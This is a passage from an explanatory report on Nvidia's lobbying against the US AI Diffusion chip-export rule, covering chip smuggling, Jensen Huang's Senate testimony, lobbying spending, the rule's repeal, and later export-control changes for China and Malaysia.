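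Shell companies would have had an easier time, because each could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year by signing a certificate. A smuggler willing to break export law would probably also sign a false certificate. Hao Global's 1,776 chips would barely have exceeded the annual limit for a single buyer. Anthropic was right that this was a loophole, and its proposal to lower the threshold would have made the rule more effective.

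Timing and BIS's limited budget would also have reduced the benefit. The restrictions applied from 15 May 2025, too late for chips already delivered to Megaspeed and for many of the servers in the Supermicro indictment. BIS would have had to review licences for most of the world with a total budget of $191 million. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made more than twice the agency's annual enforcement budget from three reported deals.

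The government could also have fought smuggling without capping chip exports to whole countries. CNAS proposed software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China, and rewards for whistleblowers. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* suggested certifying distributors and requiring approved shipping companies. These measures target diversion more directly than country caps and would burden honest buyers less.

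The rule would probably have made bulk smuggling harder from mid-2025, if BIS could enforce it, but done little about small batches. This counts against Finkle's claim that the rule would do nothing for security, but does not show that it was the best remedy.

### Huang's Senate testimony

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first public acknowledgement of smuggling after long denials.

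According to NPR, Jensen Huang told senators that he first learned of the government's Megaspeed investigation in 2024, months before he said in Taipei that there was no evidence of diversion. He said Nvidia later got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and Nvidia's general counsel stopped the sales. But he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

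Huang blamed the length of the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell servers to data centres and cloud companies. He told the committee that "along the path there are sources of leakages", according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*. Anthropic had made a similar argument about third-country buyers in its 2025 submission.

Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with all US export controls. That can be true even if hundreds of thousands of its chips reached China, because a seller does not necessarily break the law when a later owner smuggles its product. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was more guarded, giving only his "belief" that Nvidia did not sell restricted chips to buyers it thought were passing them on to China or would do so later. Whether that defence holds depends on what Nvidia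 knew about customers such as Megaspeed, and when.

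## Did the campaign end the rule, and what came after it?

Besides Finkle's public statements, Nvidia's campaign included federal lobbying, which American companies must disclose every quarter. On 25 April 2025, Finkle signed Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for January to March. It lists "Interim Final Rule (IFR) 00636", the AI Diffusion rule's document number, among the subjects of Nvidia's lobbying. Less than three weeks later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia wanted this outcome, but so did many others, and the president had his own reasons for the decision.

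### What Nvidia spent

The report listed two registered lobbyists for Nvidia, Finkle and Stewart Barber, who had worked in the White House during Trump's first term. On trade, they lobbied both chambers of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury Departments, and three White House offices, including the National Security Council. Companies do not have to disclose whom they met or what they said.

Nvidia spent $940,000 on lobbying that quarter, according to Axios (2025), more than the $640,000 that Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* reports for all of 2024. The $940,000 also covered energy, workforce policy and defence, so outsiders can't tell how much was spent on the AI Diffusion rule.

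| Period | Nvidia's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2024, full year | $640,000 |
| January–March 2025 | $940,000 |
| April–June 2025 | $620,000 |
| July–September 2025 | $1.9 million |
| October–December 2025 | about $1.45 million |
| January–March 2026 | $1.29 million |

The third-quarter figure comes from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and the early 2026 figure comes from an Nvidia filing (2026). The data service Quiver Quantitative has published two different figures for the last quarter of 2025, $1.44 million and $1.46 million. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, puts the 2025 total at $4.95 million, nearly eight times the 2024 total.

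These sums are small for a company of Nvidia's size. In the quarter when the administration dropped the rule, Nvidia cut its lobbying spending by a third, while Meta spent $5.8 million. Nvidia spent the most in a later quarter, when Congress was considering new limits on sales to China. By the second quarter of 2026, two AI developers were spending more than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

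Spending is a poor measure of access, though. Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January 2025, less than two weeks after the inauguration, and few companies can get a meeting like that, however much they spend.

### How the administration dropped the rule

The Commerce Department announced on 7 May 2025 that it intended to revoke and replace the rule. In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule" in its place. An Nvidia spokesperson welcomed the decision, saying that revoking the rule gave America a chance to lead a new industrial revolution.

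The official announcement followed on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation by burdening companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement officials to ignore the rule.

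Finkle and most of the rule's other critics had also said that it would hold back American companies. The diplomatic reason was closer to Daniel Castro's warning about alienating partners than to anything in Finkle's blog post.

BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. The first warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. BIS presumed that Huawei had made these chips in breach of US export controls, so anyone who used them might be breaking American law too. The second warned of the possible consequences of letting Chinese AI developers train or run models on American chips. The third advised companies on how to spot diversion of chips.

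The Huawei warning helped Nvidia by discouraging buyers from turning to its main Chinese rival. The administration had also dropped the AI Diffusion rule's limits on Nvidia's sales.

### When did BIS formally repeal it?

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would publish a regulation formalising the rescission of the AI Diffusion rule, and later a replacement. The announcement did not repeal the rule, and BIS took 18 months to publish the rescission regulation.

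A draft reached the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026, and BIS withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft was meant to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion rule and make way for a more streamlined system.

Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the administration could set aside a regulation by issuing a press release. On 12 May 2026, GAO found that the AI Diffusion rule "remains legally in effect". It also decided that the order not to enforce the regulation counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, because the order suspended duties that the regulation placed on every exporter. BIS should therefore have submitted the order to Congress, which could have voted to overturn it. BIS had argued that it was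 only describing how it would use its discretion.

After the decision, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule, even though nobody was enforcing it, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A prosecution was unlikely after BIS had publicly told companies they could ignore the rule, but a later administration might still have brought one.

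BIS finally repealed the rule in November 2026, as Gayed reported in his investment newsletter (*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). The repeal appears to have been part of a larger regulation on remote access that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that regulation restored the earlier licence requirements for China, Russia, much of the Middle East and other places.

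### Did Nvidia's pressure make the difference?

Nvidia opposed the rule early and loudly, but the evidence that its campaign ended the rule is limited. Carvao (2025), writing the day before the Commerce Department's first statement, noted that the rule had mixed reviews and that the hardware industry was especially critical. A month later, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* described the rescission as "in line with, if not in response to" calls from industry. No official has publicly credited Finkle or Nvidia with the decision.

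The change of president matters more, but it does not fully explain why the rule ended. Trump's officials kept Biden's limits on chip sales to China. They also kept a rule, issued the same week as the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025, that makes chip factories vet their customers. That rule was still in force in mid-2026 (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). So the officials must have had some particular objection to the AI Diffusion rule.

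The most likely explanation is that the rule restricted friendly countries. On the day of its release, two European commissioners complained that it limited sales to some EU members. Oracle and the main trade groups had opposed it from the start. Microsoft had been confident it could comply, but by late February it too was asking the new administration to remove the caps on middle-tier countries.

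David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, shared this view. He argued that the United States would win the AI race if the rest of the world built on American technology, and that the rule kept that technology from U.S. partners. According to Issue One, Sacks and his investment firm still held more than 400 stakes in AI-related companies. The White House therefore had an adviser sympathetic to the industry's case against the rule, whether or not Nvidia made that case.

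The Gulf states gave Trump a more immediate reason. He was in Riyadh on 13 May, the day of BIS's announcement, and Nvidia announced there that it would supply several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. The country cap would have limited Saudi Arabia's licensed buyers to a combined total of about 49,900 H100s through 2027. Humain could have bought more as a validated end user, but only after a security review with no deadline. Lawyers at Steptoe noted speculation that Washington would use chip access in its trade talks, and fixed caps would have left Trump with less to offer.

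Nvidia's experience with the H20, its slower chip for China, is the best test of the company's influence. In April 2025, just after Nvidia's most expensive quarter of lobbying so far, the government told it that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia expected this to cost $5.5 billion, according to Zafar's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. It later told investors it would lose another $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

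Within about a month, the same administration gave Nvidia what it wanted on the AI Diffusion rule and imposed a very costly restriction on the H20. Two decisions are limited evidence, but they suggest that in spring 2025 Nvidia could win when officials already leaned its way but could not yet change their minds on China. The rule probably would not have survived in its original form even if Finkle had written nothing, but Nvidia's pressure may have helped persuade officials to scrap it outright instead of raising the caps.

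### Chip sales to China after May 2025

Nvidia's influence over China policy soon grew. In July 2025 the administration reversed itself on the H20 chip. Nvidia could sell it in China again, and the government would take 15% of the revenue, according to Legis1. Moolenaar, of the House Select Committee on China, objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Congress then considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia.

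Days later Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, since it performs about as many operations per second as an H100 and has more memory. BIS published the conditions in the Federal Register in January 2026. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States, and buyers had to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants also had to list any remote users who were based in China or seven other places, or owned by companies from any of them.

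The AI Diffusion rule would have capped how many of these chips Switzerland could buy, but a year later the US government was prepared to license them for sale to China. Neither Finkle nor the other critics of January 2025 had publicly asked for such licenses, and most of their arguments had been about sales to other countries.

### The November 2026 rule and Malaysia

In November 2026 the administration changed direction and tightened controls on remote access to AI technology. Chinese companies could still use advanced chips remotely in data centres outside China. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over missing chips, was also suspected of selling such access, according to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

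The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. It also requires licences for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Lutnick had determined that these five countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, though sellers must report the transactions.

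BIS usually writes export controls, but it announced that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The rule came out a few days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, a post he regained later that month. His resignation is unlikely to have caused the rule. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were finishing the rule and suggested that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

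The old country caps would have restricted the Malaysian route without closing it. Malaysia was in the middle tier, so its licensed buyers would have faced the same cap as Saudi Arabia's. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, a Malaysian data centre without Chinese owners could buy as many chips as it could afford.

But the caps limited the number of chips, not who could rent them. Validated end users could have exceeded the caps, and they would have needed permission to let a Chinese customer train a model only if the training took more than 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold.

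That threshold was high. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. A Chinese company could have used 30 times as much compute to train a model in a Malaysian data centre without reaching the limit.

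The November 2026 rule deals with the customer directly and sets no cap for any country. It places fewer burdens on a Polish or Indian buyer with no Chinese clients, and it covers smaller training runs if they use "significant" computing power. Its weakness is that data centres must find out who really owns their customers, and a Chinese company can rent chips through a shell company just as it can buy them through one.

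Some of the AI Diffusion rule's ideas have returned on a smaller scale. Five countries again need licences that America's closest allies do not, and American operators again get easier terms than local ones. Finkle had called that sort of preference an attempt to "rig market outcomes".

### Who led Nvidia's campaign?

Finkle was the public face of the campaign in January 2025 and one of Nvidia's two registered lobbyists that spring. He was still filing the company's reports in April 2026, when it listed five lobbyists. The three newcomers included former aides to Republicans and Democrats. Nvidia's lobbying now covered the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act, which would all tighten controls on chips or their use.

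Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was also involved and is more senior than Finkle. He oversees the government affairs team from the company's headquarters in California, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026).

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Teter helped run a nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort to protect the industry's sales to China. It also reports that he helped direct lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. Unnamed sources told CBS that he spoke to government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

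The $10.5 million is well above the $6.24 million that Nvidia disclosed for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 combined, so it probably covers a longer period or includes the trade association's spending. CBS was also describing the campaign over China. Based on its account, Teter was the more important figure in the fights over the H20 and H200, but the account does not show who led the private effort against the AI Diffusion rule.

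Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had named Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). Teter was therefore responsible for Nvidia's compliance with the remaining limits while also lobbying officials to allow more sales.

In June 2026 Nvidia hired Bruce Andrews, a former Commerce Department official under President Obama, to head government affairs, Cherney reported. Nvidia declined to comment on the appointment and has not said whether Andrews took over any of Finkle's work. The next *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Barber signed on 18 July, still lists Finkle as a lobbyist on all five subjects Nvidia lobbies on, from trade to defence, and does not list Andrews.
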